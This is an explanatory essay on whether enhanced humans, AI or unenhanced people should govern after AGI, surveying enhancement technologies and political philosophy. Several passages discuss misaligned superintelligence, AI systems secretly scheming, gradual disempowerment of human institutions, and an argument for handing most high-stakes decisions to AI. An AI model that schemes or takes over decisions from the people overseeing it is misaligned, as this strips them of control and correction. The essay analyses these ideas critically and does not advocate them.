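# Government by enhanced humans after AGI: councils, democratic and federal designs, and protections for the unenhanced

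## What is human enhancement, and why does it raise a question of government?

Human enhancement is the use of medicine or technology to raise people's abilities above the level that health requires. A drug that keeps a rested person alert through the night is an enhancement, and so would be a brain implant that doubled a healthy adult's memory. Philosophers and doctors have debated enhancement for decades, mostly as a matter of medical ethics. It becomes a matter of government if some people come to think much better than others. Democracies give adult citizens one vote each and let them run their own lives, and a large, lasting gap in ability would give some people a reason to challenge both. That gap may open in a world that already has artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work.

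### What counts as an enhancement

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) gives the usual definition of enhancement as biomedical interventions that improve human form or functioning beyond what a person needs to get well or stay well. On this definition, whether a technology is an enhancement depends on how it is used. Surgery to strengthen an ankle is treatment for a cyclist who has injured it but enhancement for one who wants to win races. Lawmakers would therefore find it hard to ban "enhancement technologies", because a developer can nearly always point to some medical use for a product.

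The encyclopedia entry sets aside electronic tools and treats uploading minds into computers as a borderline case. A wider definition is more useful for questions of government, because the largest projected gains are in those two areas. By this definition, an enhanced person is anyone whose abilities have been raised by biological or technical means.

Cognitive enhancement improves memory, reasoning, learning or another mental ability. Moral enhancement aims to make people act better, for example by strengthening altruism or the sense of justice. One can come without the other, because biomedical interventions work on particular traits and usually involve trade-offs. Blodgett-Ford (2021) observes in *Human Enhancements and Voting* that people could reasonably dispute whether greater analytical intelligence is an improvement if empathy does not also increase. Anyone who wants to give enhanced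 people more power therefore has to specify which kind of enhancement they mean.

Enhancements also differ in degree. Blodgett-Ford, a legal scholar, calls an enhancement moderate if nobody would seriously doubt that the enhanced person is human, and extreme if people without it probably would. A consciousness spread over a network of brains and machines would be extreme. Other writers use "radical enhancement" to mean abilities far above anything humans have had. The two definitions can classify the same enhancement differently, since a society may get used to very large changes and be frightened by small, visible ones.

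### What each route can do for healthy people in 2026

No available method gives a healthy adult a large and lasting gain in mental ability. The possible routes to enhancement differ considerably in how close they are to being available and how long they would take to produce results.

Drugs are the quickest form of enhancement. Caffeine acts within the hour, and Bostrom and Roache (2008) point out in *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement* that office workers drink coffee to perform better. The ethical literature also discusses medicines that might improve memory or mood. But a stimulant wears off as the body clears it, leaving the user's underlying abilities unchanged. A pill that permanently makes people much more intelligent is still hypothetical.

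Companies already sell embryo selection. Parents who conceive by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise eggs outside the body, often have several embryos to choose from. A testing company reads each embryo's DNA and adds up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic variants into a polygenic score, a statistical estimate of how a trait will turn out. *Optimized Offspring* (D'Agostino, 2026) reports that the first commercial service opened in 2019. Orchid Health now charges $2,500 per embryo, on top of an IVF cycle that starts at around $15,000. Nucleus Genomics sells screening and IVF together for about $40,000, and its sample report card includes IQ.

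How much intelligence does this buy? The essay *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* gives a sceptical estimate that is easy to reconstruct. IQ has a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15 points. The essay takes 14 per cent as the largest share of the variation in IQ that a score of this kind could explain, and embryos of the same parents vary by only half as much, genetically, as the population does. The predicted IQs of one couple's embryos then have a standard deviation of

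15 × √(0.14 ÷ 2) ≈ 4 points.

The best of ten random draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing the top embryo of ten therefore gains about 6 IQ points over choosing at random, which matches the essay's simulation. By comparison, when the same person takes an IQ test twice within a month, the two results differ by 8 points on average. Choosing from twenty embryos would add little more than one point, and even ten healthy embryos is an optimistic number.

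Companies quote bigger figures. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, from November 2026, reports that the company projects a 14.3-point difference among ten embryos. If that is the gap between the lowest and highest embryos, it is close to the sceptics' figure of about 12 points for the same gap. Parents would gain only half of that gap, because without selection they would expect an average embryo rather than the lowest-scoring one.

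Better scores would raise these numbers somewhat. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'* describes a score that explains 12 per cent of the variance in general cognitive ability at age 25, up from 9 per cent for an earlier score. It predicted almost nothing in infancy and became more predictive through childhood, so a society that adopted embryo selection today would wait about 25 years to see its full effect. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine, or ASRM (2025), concluded that even polygenic screening for disease is unproven and that clinics should offer it only within research.

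Gene editing would change an embryo's DNA directly, so it would not be limited to the variants already present in the parents' embryos. D'Agostino reports that in June 2026 a Columbia University team described edits to early human embryos that damaged the chromosomes far less than earlier attempts. Dieter Egli, the geneticist who led the work, says the technique is not ready for use in reproduction. The start-up Preventive is also researching embryo editing. Intelligence would be hard to edit for because it depends on thousands of variants, and a small set of edits would not capture much of it. Edited children would also still need to grow up.

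Brain-computer interfaces turn brain signals into commands for a machine. They work in adults, so their effects would not take a generation to arrive. In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, to begin a pivotal trial, the late stage of testing that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, also reports that more than 30 people have taken part in the company's work and that the implant remains investigational. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists studies for people with paralysis or severe speech impairment and a planned one for people with severe vision loss, but none for healthy volunteers. Vance, in *The Merge*, profiles the first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, who can move a cursor with his mind, and also describes Musk's expectation that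 humans and machines will become one. Controlling a cursor this way is a great help to a man who cannot use his hands, but a healthy person can already do it with a mouse, and these trials do not test whether an implant can improve reasoning.

Brain emulation, the most distant route, means running a model of a particular person's brain on a computer. It would take a map of the brain's wiring, recordings of how its cells behave, and software that turns both into a working model. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides the field in much the same way. Nobody has emulated a human brain. If somebody did, the change could be abrupt, because an operator can in principle copy a program or run it on faster hardware. Any system that gives each person one vote would then have to decide how to count a person who exists in a thousand copies. AGI may shorten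 the timetables for all of these routes, but by how much is a guess.

### A continuum or two classes

Bostrom and Roache give reasons to doubt that "the enhanced" and "the unenhanced" are two separate populations. Mental abilities follow a bell curve, and an intervention that raises someone from two standard deviations below average to one below, or from an IQ of 70 to 85, is an enhancement, yet it leaves that person behind most people who never had one. They also ask what counts as an enhancement. Glasses, software that enlarges text and a personal assistant all extend what someone can do, and if aids outside the body count, nearly everyone is already enhanced. AGI would make the line even harder to draw, since an unenhanced person with a very good AI system may outperform an enhanced person without one.

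How much the enhanced and unenhanced overlap in IQ depends on the size of the gain. If both groups have bell curves with the ordinary spread and enhancement adds 6 points, a randomly chosen unenhanced person will have a higher IQ than a randomly chosen enhanced person in nearly four cases out of ten. A law that gave special powers to the enhanced as a class would then give them to many people less able than others it excluded. If the gain is 60 points, the unenhanced person will have the higher IQ only about once in 400 cases. With a difference that large, it is reasonable to speak of two classes, though people with intermediate enhancements might still fill the gap between them.

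Such a divide could form through distrust as well as unequal access. In *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*, Bognar (2025) imagines a liberal democracy in which genetic enhancement is safe, beneficial, voluntary and available to nearly everyone, and argues that the population could still split. Many citizens refuse enhancement because the science is hard to follow, the government regulates the technology and large corporations sell it, much as many people refused the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19. Bognar offers this as a sketch, not a forecast. In such a case, subsidies and free clinics would not close the gap, because the unenhanced would have chosen to remain so.

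### Fukuyama's question

If enhancement made some people far more capable while the rest stayed as they are, that would be enough to raise a question about political rights, even if nobody bred a servant class. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama gave the question its best-known form in 2002, when he asked what would become of those rights once we could "breed some people with saddles on their backs, and others with boots and spurs". Taken literally, his worry is weak. As Bognar remarks, anyone who wanted obedient soldiers or labourers would find it cheaper and faster to build machines than to breed, feed and control human beings, and AGI makes that reply stronger.

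Four ideas from philosophy bear on this question. Political equality is the principle that every adult citizen has an equal say, usually one vote each. Its main rival here is epistocracy, in which political power depends on knowledge or competence. Most people reject epistocracy today, but they live in societies where differences in ability are modest. Paternalism means restricting people's choices for their own good, as parents do with small children, and the enhanced might come to see everyone else as needing such restrictions. A being's moral status determines how others may treat it and how much protection they owe it. Fukuyama's fear concerned moral status, because he tied human rights to a shared human nature.

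Blodgett-Ford expects that unenhanced people could lose the vote if enhancement became normal and others came to regard them as disabled, and that people with extreme enhancements could lose it if their neighbours no longer considered them human. The precedent for both is the United States after the Civil War, when Black men had a constitutional right to vote but Southern states used literacy tests and poll taxes to keep them from voting.

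### Three families of design

The possible answers fall into three types. Council designs give a small body of enhanced people special power to decide, veto or advise, because they are expected to judge better than anyone else. Democratic designs keep a single electorate of equals. Blodgett-Ford takes this approach, adopting the working hypothesis that all enhanced and unenhanced humans should have a right to vote directly, and also claims that a system of government is not legitimate if some of them were shut out of its design. Federal designs divide power among self-governing territories or communities under common rules. Related power-sharing schemes guarantee each group seats or a veto within one state. These designs can be combined, as in a democracy with an advisory council or a federation in which some member states admit only the unenhanced.

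Nobody appears to have published a complete constitution for a society of this kind. Bognar notes that even the two-class scenario has had relatively little attention in recent years, as the debate over genetic enhancement moved to more practical matters. Political philosophers have argued at length over whether competence entitles anyone to rule, and ethicists have debated what enhanced people would owe to others. Neither group usually specifies how the government would be set up. Essays on internet forums and recent work on government after AGI make bolder proposals for institutions, but are often brief. The evidence about how such institutions work comes from countries that already use vetoes, reserved seats or regional autonomy to protect a weaker group from a stronger one, though in none of those countries has the stronger group been better at thinking.

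## Why might enhanced humans govern, rather than AI systems or unenhanced people?

The argument most specific to a world with AGI is about safety. AI systems will improve until nobody with an ordinary mind can follow their work or judge their plans, and no ban will hold the technology back for ever. People who cannot follow a system cannot supervise it, even if they have legal power over it. So if humans are to keep control of their future, some of them must become able to understand what the machines are doing. This argument alone supports having enhanced people supervise AI, not govern other people, though the two roles may be hard to separate once AI runs much of the economy and the state.

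### Helm-Burger's path

Nathan Helm-Burger, who has worked on tests of whether AI could help people make biological weapons, makes the argument in full in his essay *A path to human autonomy*. He plans for a bad but plausible case in which AI and biotechnology keep accelerating. He sees three options for humans in that case, and wants them to "grow to keep up" rather than become the "powerless wards of a mighty AI" or enforce technological stagnation.

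Much of the essay explains why delay cannot last. He thinks a pause on the largest training runs, the huge computations that produce new AI models, would backfire. The laboratories' researchers would turn to finding better algorithms, and the first run after the pause might produce a model thousands or millions of times more capable. A ban on all AI research would have to cover every unmonitored personal computer in the world. He would prefer to delay by having the government take over the leading laboratories and run a single secure, bureaucratic project, which might gain two or three years. But he worries that a president who controlled such a system could end democracy at will.

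In the short term, Helm-Burger would allow only tool AI, which obeys instructions and accepts correction. Researchers would meanwhile study digital people, conscious software minds with human values, in closed laboratories. They would not put these minds to work, which he says would be slavery. He thinks society will need digital people in the long run because they would share the advantages of AI. They could copy themselves, think faster than a biological brain, restore themselves from backups and improve their own design. A rogue AI would then have to overtake minds that had started improving before it did.

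He also expects tool AI to speed up work on brain-computer interfaces and gene editing. He predicts a complete scan of a human brain down to its synapses by the mid-2030s, and a working emulation perhaps a couple of years later. Enhancement would always be voluntary. He thinks it would be enough for "a brave and trustworthy few" to accept radical enhancement and keep pace with AI, while society stopped selfish or violent people from modifying themselves to gain power. There would also be limits on how fast and how far anyone could change, because competition might otherwise reward people for editing out everything except the drive to win. An "intelligence ladder" of intermediate minds would connect the most enhanced to everyone else.

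The essay is much less definite about government, and Helm-Burger admits that he has no clear plan for who should control powerful AI. He describes three ways the world might coordinate. One power might seize control by force, which he considers better than extinction or a catastrophic global war. Nations might watch one another in a standoff tenser than the Cold War. Or humanity might form a democratic world government, which he hopes for but calls "a high ask" within five years. None of these gives the trustworthy few a formal role in government, and he does not explain who would judge whether they deserved trust, before or after enhancement. He wants fair representation for unenhanced people but expects them to have limited influence over a civilisation that spans the galaxy. A council of enhanced humans would extend his argument, but he does not propose one.

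### Yudkowsky's smarter researchers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants enhanced people for the narrower job of solving alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its makers intend. He presented the idea in an interview, The Trajectory's *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*, and, with Nate Soares, in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a misaligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to kill everyone.

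They think the problem is solvable in principle but beyond today's researchers, who are poor judges of whether they have solved it. Alchemists often believed they were close to turning lead into gold, and their mistake did not destroy the world, but people who wrongly believe they have aligned a superintelligence get no second attempt. *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* reproduces Yudkowsky's guess that unenhanced researchers with a hundred years to work would still choose a plausible-sounding non-solution. On this view, giving the problem to AI does not help, because an AI clever enough to solve it would be clever enough to be dangerous, and nobody could check its answer.

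People one or two steps beyond Einstein might do better. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that they would notice when they were rationalising and stop expecting ideas to work when they won't. Such people would also be "pre-aligned", because they would have the same kind of brain and basic social motives as everyone else. This is an advantage over AI, but it applies to modest enhancement. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that their researchers would not have to stay sane while growing into minds millions of times larger. Helm-Burger's digital people might have to do something close to that, and he fears that they could lose their humanity. Enhancements that do more to help people keep up with AI therefore make it less safe to assume that those people still have ordinary human motives.

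Smarter people could be useful outside the laboratory too. In *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that they might write better treaties and policies, and that faster progress in medicine would weaken the excuse for rushing to build superhuman AI. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on intelligence amplification, argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) that more intelligence would probably reduce the danger from AI, because hardly anyone thinks that less would, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the safest. He concedes that this is not a proof. The argument also gives little support to rule by a small elite. Benson-Tilsen warns that if only a few people can use a powerful technology, they may escape society's control or drift away from its morals, and his hopes depend on enhancement being widely available.

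Yudkowsky and Soares agree that fear of a power grab by engineered geniuses is reasonable. They think the risk is manageable if the candidates are visibly altruistic from the start, enhancement proceeds slowly, and the candidates work in a well-designed institution, though they do not describe that institution. Their first step, before enhancement, would be to shut down the companies building frontier AI.

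### Handing the decisions to AI

If the wisest available mind should decide, that mind need not be human. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people should eventually give most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that reason carefully about ethics and revise their values in response to good arguments. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, a blogger who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research group. He expects AI to surpass people in virtue, because developers can aim for virtue, which evolution did not. He also expects it to be more intelligent, and fast enough to keep up if urgent decisions come faster than people can make them.

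Under his proposal, people would need strong evidence before a handoff that the systems were not secretly scheming. The systems would also need stable preferences, real skill at philosophy and a willingness to keep revising their values, and they would first have to prove themselves on smaller jobs such as running a company. Forethought's podcast with Adelstein covers several political forms a handoff could take. Voters might elect an AI representative, or the law might give political rights to digital minds, which could become so numerous that they outvoted everyone else.

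Bentham's Bulldog also rejects a compromise in which humans stay in charge and AI advises them. A beginner with a veto over the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion, would make Carlsen play worse. An enhanced human would be like a much better player than the beginner, but the veto would still usually do harm as long as the AI was better. Enhanced humans therefore cannot justify governing by superior ability if AI is abler. Their supporters have to argue that people can trust them more than AI, or that humans have a claim to govern themselves even when AI would do it better.

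Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, answers the second of these arguments by suggesting that democratic participation may matter only because it leads to good decisions. He also offers a bargain in which humans keep the solar system while AI decides how to use the rest of the universe. The argument about trust is harder for him to answer. A reader on Forethought's site pointed out that companies and states can rewrite an AI system's entire mind. Adelstein replied that AIs under a corporation's sway would presumably not be virtuous. The reader then imagined a company that builds virtuous AIs and takes control of them only after they have won political power. Adelstein's reply does not cover that case, because someone with access to a virtuous system's code could still change it after the handoff. His essay has a better safeguard, requiring AI systems from several companies to agree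 before they act, though a conspiracy might still compromise all of them.

Another reply was that an AI's ethics can't be tested against agreed answers, because philosophers disagree about basic questions, such as whether adding more happy people makes the world better. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?*, a sequel to the essay, puts the odds at about 60 per cent that people could, even in principle, build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions. It adds that AI would probably get closer to those answers than humans would, even if it fell short.

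Enhanced people with biological brains seem less vulnerable to capture than AI systems, because nobody can edit their minds like software. Emulated people would be as vulnerable as any other software. AI systems are easier to test, however, because developers can put the same system through thousands of trial decisions and see what it does, which no human candidate for a council could undergo.

### Leaving AGI unbuilt

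Nobody would need to keep pace with AGI if it did not exist. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) defines AGI as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and wants governments to stop developers from building systems that have all three. Governments would cap the computation used to train and run AI. He thinks they could enforce the cap because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. Developers of the most dangerous systems would be strictly liable, so they would pay for harm even if they had not been careless.

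Unenhanced people would then govern with the help of tool AI, which Aguirre thinks could improve medicine, science and democratic decision-making while staying under human control. Good tools might make up for the lack of enhancement without anyone having to alter their brain. Aguirre also cites existing limits on bioengineering humans as a precedent for limits on AI.

This rival proposal is the simplest because it needs neither superhuman people nor trustworthy machines, but its weakness is enforcement. Helm-Burger expects algorithms to improve until dangerous AI needs so little computing power that a cap on large computing projects would no longer prevent it. Yudkowsky's plan also starts with a shutdown, so it has much the same enforcement problem and, as the dates below suggest, might have it for several decades. Aguirre would let humanity as a whole decide later whether to lift the ban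 and build more independent systems, once it knew how to do so safely.

### The timetable

Enhancement may come too late. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its AI timelines in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration due to AI. That estimate is uncertain, and METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times.

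A child born from an embryo selected this month would turn 20 in 2047 and would probably be only slightly more intelligent than an unselected sibling. The large gains that Yudkowsky hopes for would need something like gene editing on a scale that nobody can yet perform. In *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, a LessWrong debate about his interview, a participant who works on gene editing guessed in 2025 that the technique was five to eight years away. On that guess, allowing for pregnancy, the first people edited this way would turn 20 between about 2051 and 2054.

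If slower forecasts are right, the first edited adults would arrive only a little late, or even in time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median expert date of 2050 for AI that outperforms highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century. The median among superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, is 2047. The experts give a one-in-four chance that it happens after 2065. However, the edited adults would still need years to learn their field and do the work. The panel also answered several months before METR's estimate.

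Supporters of embryo-based enhancement therefore need a very long pause. In *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A child conceived today would be 12 or 13 by then. Yudkowsky and Soares want enhanced researchers to have years or decades to work on the alignment problem. With time for those researchers to grow up, that implies a pause of perhaps 30 to 40 years. Helm-Burger doubts that any delay would last more than a handful of years. One participant in the LessWrong debate feared that dictatorships with modern surveillance could become permanent during a long pause, though another saw no sign that present technology favours them so strongly.

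Faster routes to enhancement have to work in adults. *We have to Upgrade* argues for brain-computer interfaces, but the implants now in trials are meant only for patients. One objection raised in the LessWrong debate is that a chip good enough to make a brain superhuman might be a superintelligence on its own.

Helm-Burger expects the first running human emulation in the late 2030s, which would fit a delay of about ten years. The gene-editing researcher on LessWrong thought emulation was much further off, noting that scientists had mapped a fruit fly's brain only in 2024 and still could not reproduce the fly's behaviour from the map. He also worried that an emulated person could make a million copies of themselves within hours, whereas a genetically engineered genius takes decades to grow up. The speed that makes emulation attractive could also let one person gain overwhelming power before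 anybody had agreed on rules.

The remaining possibility is that AGI comes first and then helps to enhance people. This order seems the most likely if forecasts that AGI will arrive soon are even roughly correct, and AGI might solve problems in neuroscience that would otherwise take a century. But this order removes much of the reason for enhancement, because unenhanced people would have to get through the dangerous transition on their own. They would then have to trust an AI they could not supervise to design the people who were supposed to supervise it. Narrow AI tools for biology would require less trust, because scientists could check each result by experiment. Whoever controlled the AI would also be well placed to choose who was enhanced first.

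### Power beside an abler AI

Research on gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as institutions come to rely on AI, gives reason to doubt that enhanced officeholders would decide very much if AI remained more capable than they were. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025), which introduced the term, argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they needed human participation. A government that depends on taxes from AI companies rather than on its citizens' work no longer has to keep those citizens reasonably content, and it can reach that position without a coup or any ill will.

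Enhancement restores people's bargaining power only if they can do something that AI cannot do better or more cheaply. An enhanced economist might be as productive as ten ordinary ones and still lose the job to software. Enhanced officials would also have good reasons to delegate decisions to AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes institutions handing over one decision after another because the automated system seems more reliable. Each transfer may be sensible, but together they can destroy people's ability to challenge decisions or change course.

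*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes an end to such a process in which people still vote and representatives still approve budgets, but AI systems have already chosen what reaches them. In the paper's simulation, human capacity to govern declines past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as procedures for contesting AI decisions. These dates come from a mathematical model and are weak evidence of how long a real government would last. The paper's proposed remedy, deliberately accepting some inefficiency, is more useful. A constitution could protect budgets for long-term work and require people to deliberate on certain important decisions even when AI would decide faster, because they will lose the ability if they never use it. An enhanced council would need that rule as much as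 a parliament would, though members who think faster would lose less time by following it.

Closer links between people and AI could bring a different kind of dependence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will probably have to compete with human-AI teams before they compete with fully autonomous AI, and that such teams may win through efficiency even if their work no longer reflects their human members' values. A councillor with an AI system wired into the brain would be an extreme example, because both the public and the councillor might be unable to tell whether the person or the AI had determined the council's decision.

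Enhanced people could still be useful even if AI were more capable than they are. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as in sudoku, so they might catch errors in plans they could not have devised. It is unclear how large a gap in ability this could overcome. One sceptic in the LessWrong debate asked why someone with an IQ of 200 should control an AI with an IQ of 400 any better than someone with an IQ of 80 could control the person with 200. Scores that high have no settled meaning, but the objection does not depend on the exact numbers. Another participant answered that the plan is to design an AI whose motives make control unnecessary. This is Yudkowsky's plan, and if it succeeds, enhanced people will have decisive influence only until the superintelligence exists.

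Enhanced humans could govern for longer if AI stopped improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. A treaty or a technical obstacle could pause it and give people time to catch up. A pause would also help to produce enhanced adults. Government by enhanced humans is therefore most plausible in a world that has already restrained AI, presumably under unenhanced leaders.

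Keeping power in human hands would not determine which humans held it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* rates human influence on a scale from 0 to 1 but does not specify how that influence is distributed. Humanity could therefore rate highly if a thousand enhanced councillors kept AI firmly under control, even if everyone else had no say. If the councillors lost control of their AI systems, they might still be able to overrule unenhanced people, who would then be subject to both the AI systems and the councillors.

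## Does greater ability give the enhanced a right to rule?

A laboratory that needs someone to supervise an AI system can hire the ablest candidate without wronging anyone. Ruling is different, because a ruler has power over people who had no part in the hiring. To give that power to the enhanced, their supporters need a further argument, and philosophers have had one since ancient Greece. Adapted to enhancement, it runs as follows:

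1. Some political decisions are better than others.
2. Enhanced people make better political decisions than unenhanced people do.
3. People who make better political decisions should have more political power.
4. So enhanced people should have more political power.

*Estlund on Epistocracy* sets out the traditional version of the argument that greater ability gives a right to rule, in which the rulers are a small, knowledgeable elite rather than the enhanced. Many democrats have replied that political questions have no true answers, or that citizens know the answers about equally well. Neither reply would be much use against the enhanced. The philosopher David Estlund (2009) points out in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that anyone who thinks sex discrimination is unjust already accepts at least one political truth. And if enhancement were powerful, few people could still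 believe that everyone had the same knowledge. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether deciding better entitles anyone to power.

### Plato, Mill and Brennan

Plato's *Republic* contains the most extreme version of the view that ability gives a right to rule. A class of guardians, trained to know what is good for the city, rules everyone else. A comparison with medicine makes this attractive, since a patient whose life is at stake wants a doctor's judgement and would be foolish to hold a vote. John Stuart Mill's proposal of 1861 was much milder. He would have given educated citizens extra votes, and Jay (2009) corrects a common misreading of this proposal in *Keeping Truth Safe From Democracy*. Mill wanted the educated to have enough extra votes to stop the uneducated majority from outvoting them every time, but not enough to win every time themselves. By that standard, members of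 a small enhanced minority might get several votes each, but an enhanced majority would get no extra votes, and the unenhanced might need them instead.

The modern case starts from criminal trials. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, the philosopher Brennan (2011) imagines one jury that ignores the evidence, another that decides by conspiracy theory and another that convicts a man for being a Muslim. He argues that the defendant would have no duty to accept any of these verdicts, even one that happened to be correct. From such cases he derives a competence principle, under which it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to change their prospects greatly, through a decision that is incompetent or made by incompetent or morally unreasonable people. He applies the principle to voters too, because they choose the politicians who control the police and the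 army. Citizens might have to pass an exam on basic social science and the candidates, much as drivers must pass a test.

Brennan concedes that reasonable people would dispute where any exam drew the line, and that this makes a restricted electorate unjust as well. He thinks that electorate would be less unjust than universal suffrage and would probably lead to better government.

Brennan's principle sets a minimum standard of competence and gives nobody extra power merely for exceeding it. An unenhanced person who is competent to vote today would therefore stay competent however clever other people became, unless politics itself became harder. *Finding the Epistocrats* recounts a later version of the jury example, in which the jurors honestly try to follow the evidence but fail, perhaps because the case is too complicated for them. Ordinary voters could end up in the same position if elections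 after AGI depended on questions such as whether a safety test of an AI system was sound. Under the principle, they might then lose the vote even though they were as able as before.

### Sparrow on the morally enhanced

People distrust clever rulers partly because cleverness can serve selfish aims. Moral enhancement would seem to answer that worry and so strengthen the claim to power. The bioethicist Robert Sparrow (2014) examines the consequences in *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement*. He doubts the technology will ever work, but for most of the argument he assumes that drugs, implants or genetic changes could reliably make people behave better.

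Sparrow has in mind a programme to make people more altruistic and strengthen their sense of justice. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu defend such a programme, hoping it would help to prevent disastrous climate change and terrorism with weapons of mass destruction. Sparrow thinks it would have to be compulsory, because terrorists would not volunteer and selfish people would leave the sacrifice to others. But even if everyone received the treatment, it would probably work better on some people than on others. Scientists who could produce the change could presumably also measure it, so the state could identify its most moral citizens.

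What a democracy would then owe the morally enhanced depends on why democracy is a good system, and Sparrow considers three influential answers. Elite theories hold that ordinary citizens cannot govern and that elections exist to let them choose between competing elites and remove bad ones. If democracy requires no more than that, a country could reserve office for the morally enhanced and still hold elections, in which voters would replace one group of enhanced politicians with another. Sparrow thinks the case for special privileges is strongest on this view.

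Epistemic theories value democracy because it tends to reach the right answer. A large majority can be very reliable if its members judge independently, but in a mass democracy people get their information from the same few sources, so their judgments are less independent. Morally enhanced people would presumably be better judges of what policy should aim at, so a government of them might reach better answers than the public would.

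Deliberative theories hold that laws are legitimate when the reasons for them have survived public debate. Millions of people cannot join one debate, so citizens do much of the deliberation privately, by imagining what others would say. People who can tell good moral arguments from bad ones and discount their own interests should deliberate better. Giving their opinions extra weight would then improve the result.

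Sparrow considers two ways to avoid these conclusions. The first is that the morally enhanced might refuse power unless everyone had an equal vote. He replies that if any of the three arguments is correct, they ought to govern, and would accept the role reluctantly, as Plato expected his guardians to. The second is that unequal rights might provoke a revolt. But laws that served the public better could make a society more stable, and he does not think anyone can settle in advance whether unequal rights would make it more or less so.

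Sparrow does not recommend rule by the morally enhanced. He concludes that people committed to equality should distrust moral enhancement, because if it succeeded it might justify an inequality they would deplore. He accepts that this argument has less force for anyone who does not value political equality for its own sake. Someone who supports equal votes only because people are roughly equal in judgement, for example, would have no reason for regret if that stopped being true. Sparrow also accepts that the benefits of moral enhancement might outweigh the threat to political equality.

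Sparrow's warning about a bogus science of enhancement does not depend on any theory of democracy. Astronomers saw canals on Mars for years because they expected to see them, and scientists who had spent their careers on moral enhancement might see virtue in their subjects for the same reason. Since people disagree about morality, nobody could easily prove these scientists wrong. The public would then hand power to an elite that was no better than anyone else. Rulers who knew the treatment had done nothing could also use it to justify their position. Authoritarians already claim that only they can be trusted with the nation's interests, and scientific backing would strengthen that claim. Sparrow guesses that moral enhancement will fail and that the failure will be obvious, but he fears that even debating it encourages people to believe that some of them are naturally good and others incorrigible.

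Cognitive enhancement is somewhat less open to this kind of fraud, because anyone can test people's memory or reasoning and check the answers. Someone with a high score could still have poor political judgement.

In *The Possible Effects of Moral Bioenhancement on Political Privileges*, Ram-Tiktin rejects Sparrow's conclusion. A judge presumably has a better moral character than a convicted rapist, yet has no greater civil rights, only the authority that comes with the office. On this view, political equality protects people's right to take part whatever their ability to contribute. Anyone who accepted political privileges would be denying the equal worth of human beings, and so could not be truly morally enhanced. But as Sparrow notes, many places do take the vote away from convicted felons, which weakens the comparison with the rapist. The claim that the morally enhanced would refuse privileges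 also assumes that equal votes are a basic requirement of morality, which is the point in dispute. If equal votes are only a good arrangement for people of similar judgement, the morally enhanced may recognise this and accept privileges.

Sparrow also objects that compulsory moral enhancement would make the state take sides on what good character is. *Who's afraid of Perfectionist Moral Enhancement?* replies that the same reasoning would rule out compulsory moral education, which hardly anyone opposes. Sparrow had already admitted that his criticism would apply to some programmes of moral education. But schools do not usually rank pupils by virtue for life, and the claim to power comes from such a ranking.

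### "What makes you boss?"

Estlund agrees that some people know better than others what a government should do, but he denies that this gives them any authority. He calls the inference from knowledge to authority the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Even a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, and most people have never consented to the government they live under. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he tests the idea that whoever knows best may make the laws. If that were so, Catholics' right to rule would depend only on whether Catholicism was true, and if Catholics were powerful enough, only they would have to decide whether it was.

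According to Estlund, an expert cannot justify ruling in terms that other people can accept. A justification must be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view, which include many mistaken ones but exclude those that are crazy or vicious. Requiring everyone's agreement would give Nazis a veto. An atheist can therefore object to laws based on Catholic doctrine even if the doctrine is true, but a racist's objection to equal rights can be ignored.

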